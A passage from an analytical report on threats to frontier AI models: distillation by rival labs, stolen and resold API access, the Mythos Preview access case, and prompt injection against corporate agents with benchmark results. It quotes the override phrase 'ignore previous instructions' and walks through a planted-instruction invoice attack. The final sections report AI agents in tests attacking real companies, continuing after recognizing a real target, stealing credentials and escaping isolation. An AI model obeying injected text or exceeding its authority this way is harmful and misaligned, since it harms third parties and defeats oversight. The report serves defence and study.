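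The range is also wide, because a 90% cut leaves copiers with ten times as much as a 99% cut. If the cut applied equally to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 90% would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February, and 99% would leave about 1.5 million. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a 90% cut may still leave a copier with enough to improve its model substantially.

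Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some copiers have learned to hide their requests better, the measured fall will be larger than the real one. Safeguards on one model can also push copying to others. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skill, gave up when Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Its employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

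OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, reports a test that compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra under the new ones. Automated attackers using six different models tried to extract protected reasoning, adapting their approach as they went. They could see only what a customer would see.

| Reasoning that the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
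|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If all 16,000 suspicious requests in July had sought earlier reasoning and succeeded at these rates, the operators would have obtained about 8,600 traces under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. They would presumably then have tried to extract current reasoning, and obtained about 144 traces.

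Several changes contributed to this result, and the test doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI trained the new model to refuse extraction and added classifiers that check requests and answers. The API ties each trace to the conversation that produced it and drops the trace if somebody edits an earlier message. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning, which closes the route the independent researchers had used. OpenAI also checks the commands a model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak through them (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

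An average success rate can make a defence look stronger than it is. Anthropic describes a copier that ran more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the copier then used the few successful techniques in a larger attack. One success in 500 attempts is a much more serious problem if the same method works every time afterwards than if it was luck. The attackers in OpenAI's test adapted to earlier failures, which makes the test more realistic, but a well-funded company could search for working methods for months.

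These defences have drawbacks for customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see when an agent is going wrong. If Calder Bank's agent changes the wrong loan record, a full trace could help the bank find out why, although a trace doesn't always reflect what the model did. Summaries keep some of this benefit. Anthropic puts its classifier's false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, the classifier could still block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones.

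Subtly changing answers, as the agencies advise, is riskier than blocking requests. A customer whose request is blocked knows something is wrong and can complain, but a bank wrongly suspected of copying the model might receive slightly worse loan summaries for weeks without knowing it.

### Conversations bought from other people

A company can copy a model by training on other people's conversations with it. Relay operators and other intermediaries often save the conversations that pass through them, and some sell the records. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts for its training data. It also found that MiniMax had set up a relay through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that it was set up to collect conversations.

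Account controls work badly against copying through resold records because they examine the person who sends the request. Suppose Calder Bank buys a tool for checking contracts, and the tool's vendor saves money by sending its requests to Claude through an intermediary. The bank's employees ask about real contracts at a normal pace and in their own words. They don't repeat prompts or ask for hidden reasoning, and someone pays for the usage. If the intermediary later sells the records, a company that may never have had an account can use them to copy Claude on a server that Anthropic can't see.

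Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also describes distillation from purchased logs as much harder to stop than direct attacks, since the original users were legitimate. The logs may be better training data than a copier's own prompts because they cover the work that customers want done.

Protecting the reasoning trace still helps, because an intermediary can sell only what the provider sent it, which may be just a summary. An encrypted trace is useless to the buyer as long as they can't replay it, and OpenAI has closed a route that let people recover reasoning from another user's conversation. The final answers and the customer's confidential material remain exposed.

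### Disputed motives and disputed effects

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. Chinese developers offer models that are nearly as good for far less money, often with published weights, and American developers would benefit from restrictions on them. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and its February report defended that position by arguing that Chinese developers' rapid progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because much of it came from copying. But Anthropic gave up what it describes as significant revenue by turning away these networks' traffic, and it had little reason to publicize that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its controls.

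The accused have given few detailed answers. China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back its AI industry. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The US agencies later wrote that K3's training used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report does not fully match this account. It describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, although it mentions one unnamed case of distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos class.

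Many critics also find the complaint hypocritical, since American developers trained their models on books and web pages without asking permission. That may affect how much sympathy the developers deserve, and it matters for the law, but it has no bearing on whether the copying took place. Just Security notes that the status of a model's outputs as trade secrets is unsettled, and suggests that the use of fraudulent credentials may be easier to prosecute. The article argues for sanctions, so presenting the copying as serious helps its case.

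Even so, Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved the student model. The benefit probably depends on the skill being copied, the student's design and the competence of the company training it. The agencies make a much stronger claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and only the accused companies have what is needed to do this for Kimi or Qwen.

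The providers' laboratory studies show that distillation can work well. OpenAI's student models learned more about cybersecurity from exact traces. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The company also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. These findings make the security concern credible, but neither company tested the Chinese models this way.

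It is hard to tell from traffic how much copying contributed to a released model such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities so far, and Anthropic reports that Zhipu targeted those abilities in American models before the release. Copying probably helped, but Zhipu also wrote its own hacking exercises from public collections of software flaws, and its engineers had years of experience building models. DeepSeek's progress may also have other causes, including good engineering and, if a US official quoted by Just Security is right, smuggled American chips.

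## Stolen, shared and resold access

Someone who gets hold of a working account can use a model without stealing its weights or copying its abilities. The best-documented case began in April 2026 and involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organizations access for defensive security work. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and around 40 other organizations with access. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, was not among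 them, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased models. Some members use bots to search public websites for details that developers have left exposed.

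The group needed permission to use the model and an address to send requests to. According to an extract from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use some of them and the related software. The group reportedly guessed the address from the format Anthropic used for other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models.

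The Mercor breach began with a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM, and the intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article's conclusion that the Mercor breach caused a breach of Anthropic is too strong, because knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to use it. The group learned where to look from the Mercor data but got in using the contractor's access.

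Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. The evidence about what the group did with the model is much weaker. Bloomberg's anonymous source said the group built simple websites and avoided questions about hacking, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source appears to have been the contractor, who had an obvious reason to describe the use as harmless.

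Anthropic said at first that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and had found no breach outside that environment or in its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it still had access.

Anthropic seems to have given the outcome later, in the report that disclosed misuse by contractors at data-labelling vendors. Those contractors also used Mythos Preview without permission, and Anthropic also learned of it in April, from an outside tip. The two accounts very probably describe the same incident.

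| Question | Bloomberg's source, April 2026 | Anthropic's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| How did they get in? | A contractor's permissions and a guessed address | Contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key |
| How long did it last? | From April 7 until at least April 21 | The path was open for several weeks |
| Which models did they use? | Mythos Preview and many other unreleased models | Models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview |
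| How did it end? | It had not ended | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of the tip |
| Did anyone take weights? | The source made no such claim | No |

The accounts are fairly consistent. A guessed address and a key both help in sending requests to a hidden model, and Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) also reported that the group exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys. If the path was open for more than two weeks, it existed before Anthropic announced the model, which would support the source's claim about other unreleased models. But the source's account of what the group asked Mythos to do remains unconfirmed. Outsiders also can't easily check whether anyone saved or shared the model's answers, a question EM360Tech raised.

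The Next Web calls the incident a vendor's security failure as much as a failure by Anthropic to control its model. The group clearly got in through the vendor's environment. However, a contractor's key for evaluation work should give access only to the models that the work requires, and this one apparently also gave access to the model that Anthropic was trying hardest to restrict. Anthropic's monitoring also seems to have missed the activity until an outsider reported it. The model's weights stayed protected, because the group could only send requests to the model and read its answers.

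In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. Lindner said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought that if a Discord group could get in, China must have too, but he offered no evidence.

His point about numbers is reasonable, but it doesn't explain this case. The contractor worked for a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, and a developer needs such help even if it has no customers. The case is weak evidence that corporate customers leak access, but it shows what can happen when people at another company hold credentials for a model, and every new customer adds such people. By June, Anthropic was expanding access to about 200 organizations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic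 Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

### Stolen corporate keys

The Mythos group started with a contractor who had some legitimate access, but someone who steals a customer's key needs no legitimate access at all. Anthropic has said that some misuse of its models involved credentials stolen from customers.

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how thieves can turn such keys into a business. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and two months later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It accused the group of collecting credentials that customers had left publicly exposed and using them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI Service. The group then bypassed the safeguards and sold access, with instructions for making prohibited images such as sexual pictures of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft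 to seize a website the group relied on.

A provider can't easily tell a thief with a stolen key from the key's owner because it checks the key, not the person using it. Calder Bank's key belongs on one application server, but a programmer may have copied it to a laptop, or a vendor may have saved it in a log. If a thief uses one of these copies, Anthropic's front-end servers will receive a valid key that belongs to a paying customer with a good record.

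The provider can look for changes in how a customer uses its account. If the bank normally sends loan files during office hours from one network, requests for hacking tools at 3 a.m. from another country should stand out. But a thief who has broken into the bank's server can send requests from there. Other thieves rent "residential proxies", which pass traffic through ordinary home internet connections. A large software company is also much harder to monitor than a bank with one loan assistant, since thousands of its programmers and agents may use the same account for unrelated work at any hour.

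The customer's choice of service can also make detection harder. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer doesn't see the prompts, and under zero data retention the provider has no stored conversations to compare with new ones. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are an attempt to keep some oversight of such accounts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes them as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. Providers also have to be careful about false alarms, since Calder Bank's loan officers would lose their assistant if Anthropic wrongly disabled the bank's key.

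The owner of a stolen key initially gets the bill for its use, although the provider may waive it. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that intruders had stolen cloud credentials from a vulnerable system and used them to access hosted models, including Claude. It estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. That figure is an estimate of possible damage, not of average losses or of how often such attacks happen today, and prices and usage limits have changed a lot since then.

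Whether the owner notices depends on how much the thief uses. Suppose Calder Bank normally spends $2,000 a day on Claude. A thief who uses another $100 worth may go unnoticed, because the bank's own spending probably varies by more than that. But reselling that access at a tenth of the official price brings in only $10 a day. To make real money without being noticed, the thief needs many keys and a way to spread customers' requests across them, which a relay provides.

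### Relays and resellers

A relay gives each of its customers a new key that works only on the relay, and forwards their requests through its pool of accounts. The provider sees only the relay's address and the account holder's name.

Much of the demand comes from China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

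*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes several kinds of businesses that supply the resellers. "Account farms" collect accounts in bulk, other services provide phone numbers for passing sign-up checks, dealers trade unused quotas, and brokers create false identities. Some of these businesses use stolen credit cards, and others exploit people who supply biometric data.

The security company Okta studied an English-language service called Poison Claude. The Hacker News reports that it advertised Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price. The service said it did this by opening accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that AWS offered new Bedrock accounts, and adding them to its pool. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. A similar service had nearly 970.

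The business needs so many accounts because it sells access at 5% to 15% of the official price, which means $100 of free credit brings in only $5 to $15. If the service relied entirely on this offer and each of its 881 users consumed $100 worth of answers a month, it would have to open 881 new accounts every month. AWS would bear most of the cost. Limiting free credit to customers whose identity AWS has checked would badly hurt this kind of reseller, but it wouldn't stop one who uses stolen keys.

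The loss falls on someone different in each case.

| How the reseller gets access | Who bears the cost | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen corporate key | The key's owner, unless the provider waives the bill | A known customer, perhaps using more than usual |
| Free credit on new accounts | The company that gave the credit | Many small new customers |
| Stolen payment card | The cardholder, the bank or the provider, depending on who absorbs the charge | A paying customer, until someone disputes the charge |
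| Flat-price subscription shared by many people | The provider, if the users consume more than the price covers | One unusually busy subscriber |
| Ordinary account opened abroad and resold | Nobody, if the reseller pays the full price | An ordinary customer in a permitted country |

Buyers also take risks. A relay operator can save and sell their conversations, and can advertise an expensive model while secretly using a cheaper one.

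### What a network scan can measure

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, has made the broadest outside measurement. It confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no provider hosted more than about 11% of them, so persuading one hosting company to remove its relays would have little effect.

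The increase to 80,000 doesn't necessarily mean the market grew sevenfold, because a longer search finds more relays even if the total number stays the same. The scan may also miss whole classes of relay. More than 99% of the first group ran one of two free programs, Claude Relay Service and its successor sub2api. That may mean almost all relays use them, or that relays with custom software are much harder to recognize.

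Running a relay doesn't require much skill. The sub2api software can turn subscriptions into API access, and it includes user management and billing. People have copied the project more than 8,000 times on GitHub. Its GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access through relays, seven that sell residential proxies, and two that sell accounts. According to Team Cymru, the account sellers get their accounts by exploiting promotional offers, and possibly by stealing credentials.

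Team Cymru also looked at the traffic of one cluster of relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 of these relays. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. This traffic is good evidence of heavy use from places where the providers don't allow it, but the number of users is uncertain because an address may belong to one person or a whole office.

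Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought the large uploads could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was using them for distillation. Ordinary coding could also explain the ratio, because a coding agent may send the model a long conversation and several files at each small step and get back only a few lines. Someone collecting training data, by contrast, often wants long answers to short questions. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to distinguish distillation from coding by people who wanted discounted access.

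### Why nobody knows the rate of unauthorized use

Case reports are best at showing how a control failed. The Mythos case revealed the contractor's permissions, the predictable address and the missing restriction on the key, none of which a network scan could have found. But case reports exist only for incidents that someone discovers and decides to report. The Mythos users showed Bloomberg what they were doing. A quieter group might have kept its access for longer, and nobody can calculate from this one case how many such groups exist.

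A scan has much wider coverage, but it counts servers rather than people or requests. The 80,000 relays would serve 800,000 people if each had ten users, and about 70 million if each had as many users as Poison Claude. The higher figure is hard to believe because it assumes that every small relay has as many users as a commercial service, but the server count alone doesn't rule it out. One person may also use several relays, and some relays may be idle.

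The rate of unauthorized use is the number of unauthorized requests divided by the number of all requests. Providers know the total for the services they run, though a cloud company may hold part of that data, but they can count only the unauthorized requests they detect. A careful thief who uses a corporate key looks like the customer, so the provider counts the thief's requests as legitimate and underestimates the rate. A provider with poor monitoring might therefore report less misuse than one that looks hard for it.

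A provider could better estimate how much access is stolen or shared by asking the owners of a random sample of corporate accounts to check whether they recognize recent activity. This would find some thefts that automated monitoring missed. It would still miss thefts the customer couldn't recognize, and a customer that shares its account against the rules has no reason to admit it.

### Legal means against resellers

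The legal case against a reseller depends on how the reseller got the accounts. Feldman and colleagues call the trade with China illegal and argue that Washington already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Their argument is easiest to accept when resellers use stolen cards or keys. A reseller who pays for an ordinary account in Singapore and passes on requests from Shanghai breaks the provider's terms, but it is less clear whether this is also a crime.

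Private lawsuits can work against a group that leaves enough evidence, as Microsoft's action against Storm-2139 shows, but they take time, and defendants abroad may ignore the court. The companies that host or protect a reseller's website can act faster, but they don't always want to. After Okta reported Poison Claude, the internet company Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but it appears to have declined to act against the separate address that handled customers' requests to the models.

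Export controls can also reach hosted models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that an unpublished letter required Anthropic to get a licence before offering either model to any foreign person in the world. This was a very blunt way to deal with resellers, who specialize in making foreign users look like permitted ones, because it also cut off lawful customers. The government lifted the restriction on Fable within three weeks.

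More targeted rules have gaps. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but export law did not prevent their subsidiaries from buying AI services. Developers therefore set their own limits. Anthropic refuses to serve such subsidiaries, while OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, though it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in the summer of 2026 over suspected distillation.

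Financial sanctions could close part of this gap. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that existing US rules cover AI services like other services, and can apply to API access and to distributors in third countries. But the United States has no general embargo on China, so the Treasury would first have to put a reseller or its backers on a sanctions list. American developers and cloud companies would then have to refuse them as customers, which would require recognizing a sanctioned company when it uses a relay and an account in someone else's name.

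## Attacks on model instances working inside customers' systems

An attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's input to hijack a running instance. They don't need the weights or an account, whereas someone who buys access through a relay still depends on an account in somebody's name. The customer has already connected the instance to its mail, files and software, and given it credentials to use them.

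Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that a prompt injection in one web page or shared document can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to know which companies use those agents. Anthropic considers an agent especially exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user, because it can then send the data out.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and a supplier's document together, and has to work out from wording and context which parts to obey. An ordinary program accepts commands only in certain places. Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into a web form. The comparison can create false confidence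 in filters, because a filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions" but may miss a document that presents an unwanted action as a routine check the task requires.

Financiarul's *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei* points out that the injected text creates no new permissions. An agent that sees only the three offers an employee uploaded can misreport those offers. If it works through the account of an employee who can open the whole contract archive, the same text may lead it to open the archive. An agent that can both read files and send email can leak the files, even though each permission may look harmless on its own.

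### An invoice with an instruction in it

Suppose Calder Bank has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. It can read a shared mailbox, open the purchasing archive, enter payments in the accounting system and send email. A furniture company sends an invoice for office chairs, with a note asking whoever processes it to attach the bank's other furniture contracts to the confirmation for a compatibility check. A clerk would probably ignore the note or ask a colleague, but the agent might treat it as part of the job and show the supplier what its competitors charge.

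The bank has several chances to stop this.

| Step | Control that could stop the leak | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | A simple program extracts the supplier, amount and order number, and passes only these to the agent | Unusual invoices still need someone, or some model, to read the full text |
| The agent opens the invoice | A filter checks the text for planted instructions | The note looks like ordinary business language |
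| The model decides what to do | The developer has trained the model not to take orders from documents | Training makes mistakes rarer without ruling them out |
| The agent looks for the contracts | Its identity can open only this supplier's orders | Broad access is quicker to set up |
| The agent prepares the email | A rule blocks attachments to outsiders, or an employee approves each message | An employee who approves hundreds of messages may stop reading them |
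| The email has gone | Logs show what the agent opened and sent | Someone has to check them, and the contracts have already left |

The limit on the archive is the most dependable of these controls because it works even if nobody recognizes the note as an attack. But the agent still needs permission to enter payments, so a different note could get it to pay this supplier early or accept a higher price than the order allows. Preventing that requires a check on the payment itself, such as a program that compares the invoice with the order.

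The bank might not notice the leak for some time. The agent could report that it had recorded the invoice and sent a confirmation, which would be true but leave out the attachment.

### What controlled tests have measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a three-week competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it with government institutes and several model developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

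About 3% of the attempts succeeded, from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. These were 2025 models, so the exact rates are out of date. Unlike a real supplier, the participants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange.

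That bound applies only to attackers of similar skill. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red, its automated attacker, in an internal copy of the competition's environment. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they tended to work on several models. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% with 15.

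Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so this part of the design did not favour Claude. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself. After its earlier competition, Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models, so some of the improvement may come from training against similar attacks.

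OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is four times Opus 5's, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol's lower rate of 20.0% on Anthropic's set suggests that OpenAI's set was harder.

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-Red's success rate with instructions hidden in outside content fell 18-fold, from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra, compared with a roughly threefold drop on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count success differently. Because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to how Astra would cope with unfamiliar attacks. Sol was much better at resisting attacks typed directly into the chat, which succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, according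 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Companies that connect agents to their documents and mail therefore expose them to hidden instructions, which Sol resisted less well.

A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods. Anthropic therefore also tested attacks that Gray Swan's automated tool or professional testers had refined. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

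| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03%, 23 | 0.56%, 13 | 0.18%, 4 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14%, 7 | 0.54%, 1 | 0.25%, 1 |
| Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5%, 81 | 3.70%, 11 | 0%, 0 |

In the first two tests, the safeguards were "probes", which inspect incoming material for planted instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both. Probes help some models more than others. For Claude Mythos 5, they reduced the attack success rate in coding only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

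The failures were spread unevenly across scenarios, which the averages don't show. In the graphical interface test, all of Opus 5's failures came from one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards. A company whose work resembles that scenario would face an attack success rate of about 7.5% against the same attacker, while one whose work resembles the other 13 might see no successful attacks.

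The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the last row. It also recalls that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The zero is impressive, but it comes from 1,290 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards on. A customer that builds its own browser agent around Opus 5 may have a model that failed in 11 scenarios.

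Results also change quickly from one version to the next. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the later test, Opus 5 failed in only one of 14 scenarios. The 200-attempt rates for Opus 4.6 equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If Anthropic used the same scenarios, this is a large improvement in five months, though customers that stay on an older model don't benefit.

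Most of these tests use short tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers longer office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims that attacks on leading models from every provider succeed more often in its benchmark than in others. It sells security services, so it benefits from showing that the problem remains, just as the developers benefit from showing progress.

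### From one attempt to a year of documents

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, a company that accepts documents from anyone can receive enough attempts to make at least one success likely. Suppose Calder Bank's agent processes 100,000 documents a year, of which 120 contain a well-made malicious instruction. If each instruction succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^120.

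| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|
| 3.1%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks | 98% |
| 0.2%, as for Claude Opus 5 | 21% |
| 0.02%, a hypothetical tenfold improvement | 2% |

The result depends on how many documents are malicious, not on the total of 100,000. The figure of 120 malicious documents is invented, and a bank that deals only with a few known suppliers might receive none. But a bank that processes 100,000 documents can't have employees read them all carefully, because that would leave little reason to use the agent.

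Attack attempts are not independent. If they were, a 3.1% success rate per attempt would lead to at least one success in 15 attempts about 38% of the time, but the measured figure for Sol was 20%. Successful attacks seem to cluster in certain scenarios, so repeated attempts against a well-protected agent may achieve little. But an attacker who finds a poorly protected agent can reuse the same document, perhaps at hundreds of companies that bought the agent from the same vendor.

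PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says that even if only 1% of a skilled attacker's attempts succeed, the risk is meaningful. How much it matters depends on what the agent can do. Calder Bank might accept a 21% chance of leaking a furniture price list, but it probably wouldn't accept the same chance of making a fraudulent $2 million payment.

### Cases in corporate products

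In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or file. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing an instruction for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email alongside internal documents and leak information from those documents through a web address that loaded automatically.

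The attack could reach whatever Copilot retrieved on that employee's behalf. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email, and its restrictions on outside links still left a way to send data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customer who had lost data. EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack could work in a widely used product, but not that criminals had used it.

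In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for sales websites, to take companies' data without any prompt injection. Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and the tokens, a kind of credential, let it read those records. The intruders exported data from more than 700 organizations, by Google's estimate, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that could get them into other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, and Salesforce disabled the connection.

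Training a model to resist injected instructions would not have prevented this, because the intruders could use the chat agent's permissions directly without deceiving it. A company that connects an agent to its records should ask who stores the token, which records it lets the holder read, and how quickly the company can cancel it.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, as well as the memory that an agent keeps between tasks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing tools for injecting prompts into agents through outside content.

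A better-documented loss in 2026 came from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking exercise, treated the real internet as part of a simulation and published a malicious software package on a public registry. One of the 15 systems that ran the package was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The code stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to enter more of the company's systems.

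The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, and Anthropic later notified the company and stopped its cyber tests. The scanner had the same weakness as the invoice agent, because it handled material from strangers on a system with access to valuable credentials. In this case, though, nobody hijacked the model by injecting a prompt.

### Exceeding authority without an attacker

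Agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Anthropic found the Mythos 5 case when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In six runs, three models had reached three organizations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the system was real. An internal research model also broke into a real company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was unrelated to the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had escaped from isolation through a previously unknown software flaw.

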